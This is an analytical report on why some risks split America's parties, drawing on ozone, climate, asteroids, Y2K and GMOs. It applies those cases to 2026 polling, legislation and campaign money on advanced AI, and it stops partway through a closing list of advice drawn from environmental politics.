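Jochim and Jones found that few issues split the parties when they first appeared. The split tended to come later, when officials put a law into practice and it became clear who would have to pay or change. The climate case fits this pattern. Republicans helped approve a convention without binding limits in 1992, then fought an energy tax the following year. The absence of a split in an issue's first few years is therefore weak evidence that the parties won't divide over it later.

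One of their results does not fit the climate case well. Environmental votes showed slightly more overlapping divisions after 1980 than before, although the change was not statistically significant. Their category probably included many local disputes over land and water, which would hide a widening split on climate. *Economic Interests, Partisan Politics, and Environmental Polarization*, which covers congressional votes from 1971 to 2016, did find that the parties had divided after early agreement, and that economic interests still influenced votes.

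*Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) used a neural network to score 408,464 news episodes from 2013 to 2025. Partisan language on television also varied a great deal by topic, and it was stronger on Fox News than on CNN or MSNBC for every topic analysed.

The timing is also a problem for the general trend as an explanation. The gap between the parties' voters on environmental spending closed during the 1980s, when the parties in Congress were already separating. In 2003, just after the last overlap between the parties in the House disappeared, the Senate approved the Moscow Treaty by 95 votes to 0.

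General polarisation probably made each of these risks more likely to become partisan. The members whose views overlapped with the other party's were the most likely to work with it on them, and nearly all have gone. That helps explain why splits are now so deep once they open. But polarisation doesn't explain why climate change divided the parties and asteroids did not.

### Small numbers and two more cases

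Even if each of the seven conditions could only be present or absent, they could combine in 2⁷ = 128 ways. The table has only six rows, so many other combinations would fit it as well as the two above. The cases also aren't independent. Dana Rohrabacher, for example, played a part in the politics of ozone, climate and asteroids. Anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each case turned out, so it is tempting to call an industry's opposition "strong" where the parties split and "temporary" where they didn't. All five risks reached Congress, so dangers that politicians ignored are missing. The cases also all come from the United States. Canada's parties agreed about COVID-19 in the weeks when America's were dividing.

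Cases outside the table provide a modest check on these explanations. One is the "Y2K" problem of the 1990s, when many computers stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated the country's repair bill at about $100 billion. The problem was in the news constantly during 1999, and a Democratic administration ran the federal response while a Republican Congress was impeaching and trying the president. If cost, salience and general hostility between the parties were enough to make a risk partisan, Y2K should have divided them.

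The Year 2000 computer problem mostly didn't divide the parties. Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican, and Christopher Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, led a special Senate committee on it. Stephen Horn, a California Republican, graded federal agencies on their progress, which put pressure on the administration to do more of the repair work both parties wanted. Companies had to pay for repairs whether or not Congress passed a law, because their computers would otherwise have failed. This supports the idea that a cost divides parties when a group can avoid it by winning a political fight.

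The only partisan dispute was over that kind of cost. Business groups wanted limits on lawsuits over computer failures, and trial lawyers, who were allied with Democrats, opposed them. The House passed its first version of the bill 236 to 190, largely along party lines, and a compromise version 404 to 24.

In a 2016 Pew survey, about four in ten people in each party thought genetically modified foods were worse for health than other foods. Opinion was this similar even though the issue had organised interests on both sides, with growers and food companies facing consumer and environmental groups. Distrust of large corporations could also easily have made it a Democratic cause.

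That year the Senate voted 63 to 30 for a national labelling rule that overrode stricter state laws. Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican, and Debbie Stabenow, a Michigan Democrat, had negotiated it, and Bernie Sanders opposed it. Farming states elect members of both parties, so the industry did not need to rely on one party. This fits Karol's view that an organised group divides the parties when it aligns with one of them. But the stakes for most voters were also low, and anyone who disliked the products could buy something else.

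### Did agreement produce better policy?

Jeffrey Heninger argues in AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* that partisanship did not help the movement get more done. He counted major American environmental laws and amendments since 1945 and found clearly more from the 1960s to the 1980s than before or since. The Senate unanimously approved four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but the United States has never ratified four others that it signed between 1989 and 2001. Presidents have since relied on executive action, which the next president can undo.

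The pattern is real, but partisanship is only one possible cause. Another is that Congress sets up a basic framework, such as the first clean air law, only once, so later Congresses have less left to build. Heninger drew his list largely from statutes that the EPA administers, so it favours laws that set up that framework. He also leaves out the most important counter-example, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which Democrats passed without a Republican vote.

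According to the progressive Roosevelt Institute's *Where America's Clean Energy, Manufacturing, and Emissions Trajectories Stand* (2026), forecasters expected the act to put between $400 billion and $1.2 trillion into clean energy. Companies announced 2.4 times as much clean investment in 2022–2024 as in the three years before. No climate measure that both parties supported came close to this scale.

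Republicans cut back the Inflation Reduction Act three years after it passed, in a tax law that no Democrat voted for. Wind and solar projects now get the main electricity credits only if they began construction before 5 July 2026 or start producing power before 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025). Other zero-emission plants have until 2033 to begin construction and still receive full credits. Companies cancelled investment equal to 5% of newly announced investment in 2023, and the share rose to 41% in 2025.

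Modelling groups differ widely on how much the 2025 law will weaken emissions cuts. The Roosevelt Institute compares three groups, which had expected emissions in 2035 to be 40% to 45% below their 2005 level under the 2022 act. Under the 2025 law, they expect 25% to 41%. Rhodium Group's *What Passage of the "One Big Beautiful Bill" Means for US Energy* projects that the country will add less than half as much new clean generating capacity by 2035 as it would have without the law. But Republicans in Congress, who had started from proposals to abolish the credits completely, ended up defending many of them. This suggests that a partisan law can survive in part if it creates enough beneficiaries in the other party's states.

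Cross-partisan programmes have tended to survive but lack money. Congress has not repealed the 2005 asteroid target, but NASA is still far from meeting it. Congress provided no money for the search at first, and NASA's Office of Inspector General wrote in 2020 that NASA itself had consistently underfunded it.

More recently, the consensus has led to more funding. The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget* reports that Congress gave the asteroid telescope $300 million for 2026, more than the $266.3 million the White House had requested, in a year when the administration wanted deep cuts to NASA's science.

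Agreement between the parties seems to make a policy last but not to make it large. One party acting alone can adopt a large policy that the next government then reduces. Which approach is better depends on the remedy. Telescopes and vaccine stockpiles need steady money for decades. Treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so a partisan split can block arms control agreements. Cutting emissions requires large policies that last, and neither approach has produced them in the United States. *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* argues that serious action on climate may require some Republicans to break with their party, because even in a polarised era one party alone enacts few major laws.

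It is not yet clear how much cross-party agreement on pandemic preparedness can achieve after a partisan crisis. On 24 November 2026, U.S. Representative Lori Trahan and Neal Dunn introduced a cross-party bill to renew the preparedness law (Trahan, *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act*, 2026). Renewal would restore the programmes' legal authority, but Congress decides their budgets separately, and CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* describes agencies asking for much more money.

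## Advanced AI: public opinion and party signals up to December 2026

Nobody yet knows whether advanced AI will become a partisan issue. The term covers the most capable systems from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of the dangers people associate with these systems are global, such as a system escaping human control or helping someone make a biological weapon. Others are local, such as lost jobs or the arrival of a data centre, a large building that houses the computers AI runs on. In 2026 similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to keep AI under human control. They differed much more on competition with China and on whether they trusted the government and the companies.

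### Concern since 2021

Pew has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. It has changed little since, and was again 52% in June 2026, in a survey of 3,488 adults.

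The total stayed steady, but opinion shifted in both parties. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats in the early years, but Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, found that the gap had shrunk from 13 points in 2023 to 1 point by June 2025. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Among Republicans, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025.

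Nearly equal worry among Democrats and Republicans in one year is weak evidence of lasting agreement, because the two trends may be crossing. Polls from 2026 suggest that they did cross, with Democrats more worried than Republicans on most questions, although the questions differ from Pew's.

### Distrust changed sides

People's confidence in those who are supposed to manage AI changed more than their concern about it. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), repeating two questions from 2024. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the results by party.

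| Share with little or no confidence in… | Republicans, 2024 | Democrats, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 54% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 59% | 53% | 65% |

The first row mostly reflects who was president. Joe Biden was in office for the first survey and Donald Trump for the second, and each party's supporters had more faith in a government run by their own side. Opinion on environmental spending moved similarly when the presidency changed parties. A Democrat who doubts that Trump's officials will regulate AI well may want much stricter rules, so this distrust isn't the same as opposition to regulation. In Pew's survey of March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI and 36% trusted the US government. Among Republicans, 33% trusted the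 EU and 54% the US government.

The second row is harder to explain this way, because voters don't elect the people who run AI companies. The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar change in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of companies' reputations. Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same view of AI companies in 2024, but Democrats' opinions have since worsened while Republicans' have improved. The newspaper notes that the shift coincided with an administration that favours AI development and deregulation. Democrats may have come to see the companies as Trump's allies, which would be an out-party cue like those in the climate case, but polls taken two years apart can't confirm that.

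### How many people fear extinction

Estimates of how many Americans think AI could end humanity vary widely with the wording. In September 2026 a Politico poll found that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). In a Quinnipiac University poll from the same month, 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, according to the headline of *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But when The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, only 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

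These results are compatible, since a person can be concerned about an outcome, or think it possible, without thinking it likely. But a headline about most Americans fearing extinction depends on a question that is fairly easy to agree with.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) has compared the parties on a related danger, the loss of human control. AIPI isn't a neutral pollster, so its results need some caution. Its *New Polling* (2026), which announced an earlier survey, includes a call for "AI legislation now" from Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network. AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters, all volunteers from online panels, on 10 and 11 June. It found that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, while 87% and 82% said that losing control of AI was a serious risk and that Congress should make sure someone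 deals with it. The sample included only about 340 Republicans, so chance alone could produce a 5-point gap.

Both items were agree-or-disagree statements, a format that tends to inflate agreement, and neither included a downside. AIPI also asked voters to choose between pairs of policies. Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation 78% to 8%, and beat a temporary ban on more powerful systems 66% to 21%. These questions are better tests because each policy had an alternative, although no regulation at all is a weak one.

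AIPI concludes that partisan differences are negligible and that the widest gap in the study was 11 points, on export controls, but at least two gaps were wider. The gap was 14 points on whether to ban a local data centre when the alternative was one with no AI rules. It was 12 points on formal government review of the most advanced models before release, which 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported, according to the Miami Herald. On a similar question that AIPI highlights, the gap was 2 points.

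The broader finding probably holds, because a more neutral survey had similar results. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults, including similar shares of Democrats and Republicans, thought keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government.

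### Where the parties differ

The gaps are wider on other questions about AI. The table adds figures from three polls. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) is based on the center's June survey. Fox News (2026) polled voters in May. A minus sign means more Republicans than Democrats gave the answer.

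| Subject and answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap, in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control: Congress should make sure the risk of losing control is addressed | 87% | 82% | 5 | AI Policy Institute |
| Speed: AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |
| Jobs: worried about losing work or hours to AI | 37% | 21% | 16 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Data centres: oppose new ones in my area | 57% | 38% | 19 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
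| China: very or extremely important that the US leads in AI | 34% | 54% | −20 | Pew Research Center |
| Cooperation: the US should coordinate AI rules with other countries | about 60% | about 40% | about 20 | Fox News |

All of these gaps are much smaller than the 54-point gap between the parties on the cause of global warming, but most are larger than the 7-point gap on asteroid monitoring.

The partisan gap on whether AI is advancing too quickly may be recent. In a YouGov (2026) poll from 29 May to 1 June 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought it was, a gap of 5 points. Four months later, the Republican figure in the AP-NORC poll was 12 points lower and the Democratic figure 5 points higher. The overall share was almost the same in Pew's February poll (63%) and AP-NORC's (64%).

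Part of the difference between the two polls may come from their methods, since YouGov draws its samples from volunteers. But politicians and executives had also begun to argue publicly about the speed of AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown to let regulation catch up, and that Trump opposed one because he feared China would gain an advantage. If Republicans were following him, this would be the first clear effect of a party leader's signal on opinion about AI. Asking the same question again with the same pollster would give much better evidence than comparing these two polls.

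**Jobs.** In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% of Americans thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Democrats are more worried than Republicans about their own work. In Annenberg's survey, about half of Democratic workers were worried, compared with just under a third of Republican workers. This gap of about 20 points is smaller when people who don't work are included. The parties still agree, at least in general terms, on what the government should do. AP-NORC found that similar shares of both wanted it to prioritise protecting workers.

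Data centres are the part of AI that people can see from their homes. Democrats object to them more, but more Republicans also oppose them than support them (38% to 28% in Annenberg's survey), so opposition is still cross-partisan. It was increasing in July, according to the headline of Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026).

Some of that opposition depends on the alternative. When AIPI asked voters to choose between banning a local data centre and allowing one with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety and job-protection rules, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the regulated data centre. AIPI also reports that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans would accept a regulated data centre, but those figures seem to come from a question that offered only regulated and unregulated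 ones, so they exaggerate how many people want one nearby. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), Fox News pollster Daron Shaw called opposing data centres "a short-term win" for politicians because opinion about AI could still change.

**China.** The parties differ more over how much a lead in AI matters than over who has it. Pew found that more people in each party thought China was ahead than thought the United States was, by 43% to 9% among Democrats and 30% to 17% among Republicans, with about a third of each party unsure. Democrats were less likely than Republicans to call leading important. In the Politico poll, Americans split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the risk, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead.

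Wording makes a large difference here too. Fox News asked voters in a December 2025 poll to choose between careful development to manage potential risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose rapid development, but most of them did not.

Concern about China can also make Republicans more willing to regulate. In AIPI's survey, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls on AI software and hardware. Republicans were also more likely to want the government to test the most capable models for national security threats (65% to 56%) and to require developers to meet cybersecurity standards (71% to 65%). Politicians can therefore cite competition with China to argue either against slowing AI development or for controls, and which argument Republican voters hear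 more often depends on their leaders.

The polls also disagree about age. AIPI found that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. In Pew's June survey, the figures were 55% for adults under 30 and 59% for those 65 and over. AP-NORC found young adults more worried about speed than older ones. This disagreement is a reason to trust AIPI's figures for small groups less than its totals.

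### A low priority that neither party owns

Few voters treat AI as one of the country's main problems. In a July 2026 poll that the news outlet Puck (2026) used, 2% of voters named AI as the most important issue and another 2% named it second. A total of 6% named the environment and climate change first or second. In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but didn't rank it in their top two.

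This is understandable, since people also expect their own deaths without mentioning them to pollsters, and a voter may not see anything politicians could do about AI. Whatever the reason, few people will vote on AI alone, and leaders have room to influence opinion on it, as they do on climate change and arms treaties.

Neither party had a clear reputation for handling AI. In an NBC News poll that The Greek Courier (2026) reproduced in March, 20% of voters thought Republicans were better on AI, 19% thought Democrats were, 33% thought neither was, and 24% thought the parties were about the same. Both parties scored lower on AI than either did on any other issue in the poll. Bill McInturff, one of the pollsters, called the issue "up for grabs".

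Little had changed by September. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. Even among the parties' own supporters, only about half trusted their own party more, and roughly three in ten chose neither. Only 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI, while 67% disapproved.

A Fox News (2026) poll of 1,001 registered voters in April seems to show something different, with 51% preferring the Democrats on AI and 46% the Republicans. Those figures add up to 97%, so many people who trust neither party probably chose their usual one. In the poll, 84% of Republicans chose their own party.

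### Opinion outside the United States

Concern about AI isn't strongly tied to the left or the right in most countries studied. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Participants compared pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, which varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

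People chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. This effect was roughly four times as large as that of either other feature. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety, and no clear preference between national and international rules. Participants' position on a left–right scale made no difference to these choices or to their general support for regulation. How risky and unpredictable they thought AI was did matter, as did how much they expected it to affect them.

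But the proposals carried no party names. The students in Cohen's study also had sensible preferences between welfare plans until they learned which party backed each one. Lundgren and Tallberg's study is good evidence of what people want before politicians take sides, but not of what they will want afterwards. An experiment that attached real politicians' names to the same proposals would show how much party cues could change those preferences.

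A German study may offer a hint. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed interviews with 1,506 people from June 2023, using a statistical model that estimates which answers depend on which others. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment, measured by the party people planned to vote for, and on whether people thought existing policy was adequate. The two studies can both be right, because someone's choice of party provides information that their place on a left–right scale doesn't. Voters also hear about AI from their parties, but get no such guidance from their position on a seven-point ideological scale.

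### What officeholders have done

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later, he ordered officials to remove any policies that hindered American leadership in AI.

In May 2025 House Republicans passed a large tax and spending bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. No House Democrat supported it. The clearest vote came on 1 July, when the Senate removed the moratorium by 99–1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

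Senators agreed less than the 99 votes for removing the moratorium on state AI laws suggest. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had led the effort for the moratorium and negotiated a shorter version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who worried about protections for children and musicians. When she abandoned the deal and proposed removing the provision, Cruz voted with her. Many Republican senators would evidently have accepted some limit on state laws. Still, Blackburn's objection was enough to defeat a proposal that the president's allies wanted, and neither party had yet made the question a test of loyalty.

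In December 2025 Trump pursued the same goal by executive order. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft a national law that would override many of them. The order said the draft shouldn't override state laws that protect children, which suggests that the White House expected to lose Republican support on child safety. His plan for a national law has little backing from voters of either party. In AIPI's survey, 20% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats wanted to bar states from regulating AI, and the most popular choice in both parties was to let states act until Congress does.

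Trump's position then softened somewhat. In May 2026 the Miami Herald wrote that he had begun with a light regulatory touch but was reportedly considering government oversight of new models. On 2 June he signed an order asking developers to submit their models voluntarily for a review of security risks. Voters in AIPI's survey a week later preferred a required review to a voluntary one by 65% to 22%. But the order matters politically because a Republican president had accepted that powerful models might need checking before release.

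States have also passed AI laws. In September 2025, California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law that December. Republican-led Texas also passed an AI law in 2025, but it mainly bans specific abuses, such as systems designed to encourage self-harm or crime. Both parties therefore regulate AI, but the California and New York laws address catastrophic risks more directly. If that difference persists, voters could come to see catastrophic risk as a Democratic issue, even though Republican voters share the concern.

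### Divisions inside each party

Republicans disagree publicly about AI. Trump and Cruz want national rules that favour rapid development, and David Sacks, as the White House adviser on AI, pressed for them in 2025. Blackburn opposed the moratorium, as did Josh Hawley, a Missouri senator, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Georgia representative. Greene said she had voted for the House bill without knowing it contained the moratorium. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has defended the right of states to regulate AI. Opponents' reasons include states' rights, suspicion of large technology companies, jobs and the safety of children.

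Hawley has gone furthest in addressing the concerns of AI safety researchers. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed requiring developers to submit advanced AI systems to a federal testing programme before release. A month later they introduced a bill to stop companies offering children AI companions, which are chatbots that imitate friends or partners.

Republican voters seem closer to Hawley than to Cruz on the principle. In May 2026 a Politico poll found Trump's voters more optimistic about AI than Kamala Harris's, but doubtful about letting the industry develop it without government safeguards. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and lead author of the administration's AI plan, told Politico that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the case for no regulation.

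Democrats are also divided, mostly between those who want the investment and those who fear the technology. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, wrote a bill to make AI developers take precautions against catastrophic harm. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, opposed it and Newsom vetoed it, partly out of concern for the state's technology industry. A year later Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener that relied mainly on disclosure. Bernie Sanders has called for a national halt to new data centres. Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, has courted companies such as Amazon to build them, though the Miami Herald reports that he now wants data-centre developers to supply their own energy or pay for new generation.

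Because of these factions, a politician's party is a poor guide to their position on most AI bills, so AI resembles abortion in the late 1960s more than climate change today. But politicians who oppose a moratorium, such as Hawley and Sanders, could still disagree about who should regulate the companies afterwards.

### Campaign money

Organised groups now spend money on both sides of the issue. In August 2025 AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It supports candidates who favour light national rules over state regulation. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the Democratic New York legislator who had sponsored that state's AI safety law.

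Two former US representatives, Republican Chris Stewart of Utah and Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma, founded a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who favour safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

Both networks set up separate committees for Democratic and Republican candidates. By Karol's account of how parties change sides, this matters more than the amounts of money involved. Fossil-fuel companies and environmental groups became attached mainly to different parties, which gave politicians a reason to take opposite positions on climate change. Neither the AI industry nor its critics had sided with one party when the two networks began. The industry was also divided, since two of its leading companies had ties to opposing networks.

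Data centres could upset this balance more quickly than catastrophic risk could. They became prominent in major races before the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Unlike an off switch, they burden particular places and offer jobs and tax revenue in return. Both parties represent people who gain from data centres and people who lose from them.

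## What would keep concern about advanced AI cross-partisan

The partisan splits in the earlier cases fit two kinds of conflict, one between interests over a costly remedy and one over political standing. How much a conflict of interests threatens cross-partisan concern about AI depends on the remedy, while the contest over political standing has already begun around AI.

### What safeguards would cost

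The proposals before Congress in September 2026 ranged from reporting rules to prison terms. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, writes that John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, wanted companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), pause advanced development and threaten violators with up to 20 years in prison. These remedies resemble different cases:

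| Condition | Testing and reporting rules | A pause or ban |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, and who pays | Small; large developers | Very large; developers, investors, chip makers |
| Organised losers | Few, mostly investors who oppose regulation in general | Most of the industry |
| Demands on ordinary people | None | Slower improvement in tools they use |
| Fit with Republican principles | Mixed (regulation, but also national security) | Poor (regulation, and China might gain) |
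| Closest case | Ozone | Climate change |

The safest of these judgements is that testing rules would cost little. California and New York already have transparency laws for large developers, which the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* describes as almost identical, so a similar national law would add little cost. Senator Capito supported the Kigali Amendment on HFCs for the same reason.

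Stricter rules on AI would need something like the CFC substitutes that ended the ozone dispute, in this case a way to make powerful systems reliably safe at about the price of unsafe ones. Nobody has one yet. The threat of regulation helped produce the CFC substitutes and might do the same for AI, but chemists had promising candidates within two years of the first warning about CFCs.

### Companies that warn about their own product

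Coal and oil companies paid for campaigns that cast doubt on the danger of their products, but by September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google were calling for the AI race to slow down. An energy researcher's article in the magazine Resources suggests that companies would want federal rules because, without them, none has an incentive to slow down alone. American CFC makers had a similar reason to want a treaty that also bound their European competitors.

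David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, answered that worried companies could slow themselves down, and House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed. Some of Trump's allies in venture capital think the leading companies are trying to lock in rules that favour them. Oil companies never faced that suspicion, because they were asking not to be regulated.

The AI industry isn't united behind restraint. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman as giving $25 million to the campaign network that opposes state regulation. Opposing state laws is consistent with wanting a single national law, but the donation shows that a company's public warnings are a poor guide to what its leaders will pay for.

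The comparison with ozone is weakest on company incentives. DuPont could give up CFCs and sell the replacement, but an AI developer that stopped building stronger models would give up the growth its investors are paying for. Companies may therefore support regulation in principle but fight the details, as some makers of HFCs did in 2022.

### China and the president

The race with China makes limiting AI more like arms control, because the value of a limit depends on what a rival does. The Senate's unanimous vote in 1997 against a climate treaty that exempted developing countries suggests that both parties might oppose a pause that bound only American companies. An agreement that included China would be easier to defend, especially if a Republican president signed it, since Democrats have voted for every Republican president's arms treaty that reached the Senate floor. But inspectors would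 find it much harder to check how a rival trains its models than to count its missiles.

Trump, who has staked a great deal on AI, blamed the new warnings in September on "negative forces" and said, "Whoever wins AI wins." Republicans who repeat the warnings now contradict the president, as Republicans who urged caution about COVID-19 did in 2020. Some have done so anyway. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan and a Trump ally, said that a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had convinced him that development must slow down.

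Trump could keep concern about advanced AI cross-partisan by signing an AI testing law. Democrats would have little reason to oppose it, and Republicans would have political cover to support it. He could sign it without changing his mind about the AI race with China, because a hawk can present testing as protection against Chinese spies and hackers.

### Champions in both parties

Few members of Congress have spoken publicly about losing control of AI, but they come from both parties. *Best practices already exist*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, counts 39 members who had discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence by mid-2026. Of these, 18 were Republicans and 21 were Democrats. State transparency bills have also come from both parties. Of the nine that the German Marshall Fund counted, Democrats proposed four, Republicans four, and members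 of both parties one.

A wider count, however, found a clear partisan split. For *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, a NOTUS reporter sorted 256 members in June 2026 by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI and fewer than 15% were generally critical, while nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical and fewer than 15% were generally positive. The share who were critical was therefore about 45 points higher among Democrats, close to the partisan gap among voters on whether climate change is a very big problem.

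The reporter acknowledged that her sorting was subjective. She moved about a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed" after their offices objected. She also measured attitudes to AI in general, so a Republican who wants faster permits for power lines counts as positive even if he would support safety tests. No Republican she spoke to opposed all regulation. The two counts are compatible, since the 39 members are only about 7% of Congress.

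On AI, Congress in 2026 resembles Congress on climate in the early 2000s, when John McCain sponsored a cap-and-trade bill while much of his party leaned the other way. But McCain's cause was associated with Democrats, while the Republicans who worry about AI have conservative reasons of their own, which helps keep the concern cross-partisan. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a letter in which 17 Republican governors opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws because it took away states' power to protect their citizens.

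The parties also seem to have divided over regulation before they divided over the danger. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), a study of surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Democrats and Republicans in local government had similar views of AI's effects but differed on policy. By the second survey, most of the Republicans had come to support government regulation. The main dispute at the climate hearings of 1995 was also about remedies, and the disagreement later spread to the danger itself.

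### Who writes the main bill

In June 2026, Lori Trahan, the Democrat who also co-sponsored the pandemic bill, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed draft national rules that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the plan did too little about advanced AI.

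The Senate seemed to be moving faster. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators' draft gave AI companies a legal duty of care and overrode state laws. By 29 September the talks had stopped. Ted Cruz, who was negotiating with Klobuchar, said that the parties still had no agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

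Both drafts traded federal safety duties for limits on state laws. Manufacturers accepted a similar trade on HFCs, partly to avoid different rules in each state. The trade is politically riskier on AI, because voters in both parties dislike overriding state laws.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, so they could soon write the main bill alone. It would still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature to become law. A bill that passed the House on Democratic votes and then failed would not change any company's behaviour, but it would show voters which party supported AI safeguards and which opposed them. The 1993 energy tax had a similar effect on climate policy. In September, though, Democrats agreed that the issue was urgent but not on a policy. Winsor (2026), in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, describes strategists urging the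 party to claim the issue and leaders who seemed reluctant.

Concern about advanced AI could still become partisan after both parties agreed on a first law. Jochim and Jones found that parties tend to divide when officials put a law into practice, so the split might come when an agency first blocks an AI model.

### What a visible disaster would do

Past crises have had opposite effects. Several outbreaks led Congress to strengthen the preparedness law, but COVID-19, which required far more of people, divided the parties.

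People might also fail to recognize an AI disaster as one. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* questions whether they would connect a pandemic with AI if someone had created it with an AI model's help. It adds that governments might be too busy with the disease to regulate AI while development continued. According to *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a disaster works as a warning only for people who already understand what it signifies. The ozone hole seems to have worked this way.

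If the cause of an AI incident were unclear, each party could blame whatever suited it, such as weak regulation, a foreign government or a disliked company. The least divisive incident would have an obvious cause and a response that disrupted few people, such as a company withdrawing a faulty system. If officials had to switch off services that millions of people rely on, the response could become as partisan as pandemic measures did in 2020.

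September 2026 was a mild test of cross-partisan concern, with alarming warnings but no disaster. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used the moment to press for a vote on their AI bill. Two weeks later, the Senate's other talks had stalled.

### Advice drawn from climate change

Jeffrey Heninger ended his history of environmentalism with six pieces of advice for other movements, with AI safety in mind:

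- Find allies in both parties.
- Keep working with a party after it starts to turn away.
- Don't propose flawed bills and lose.
- Don't take on unrelated goals.
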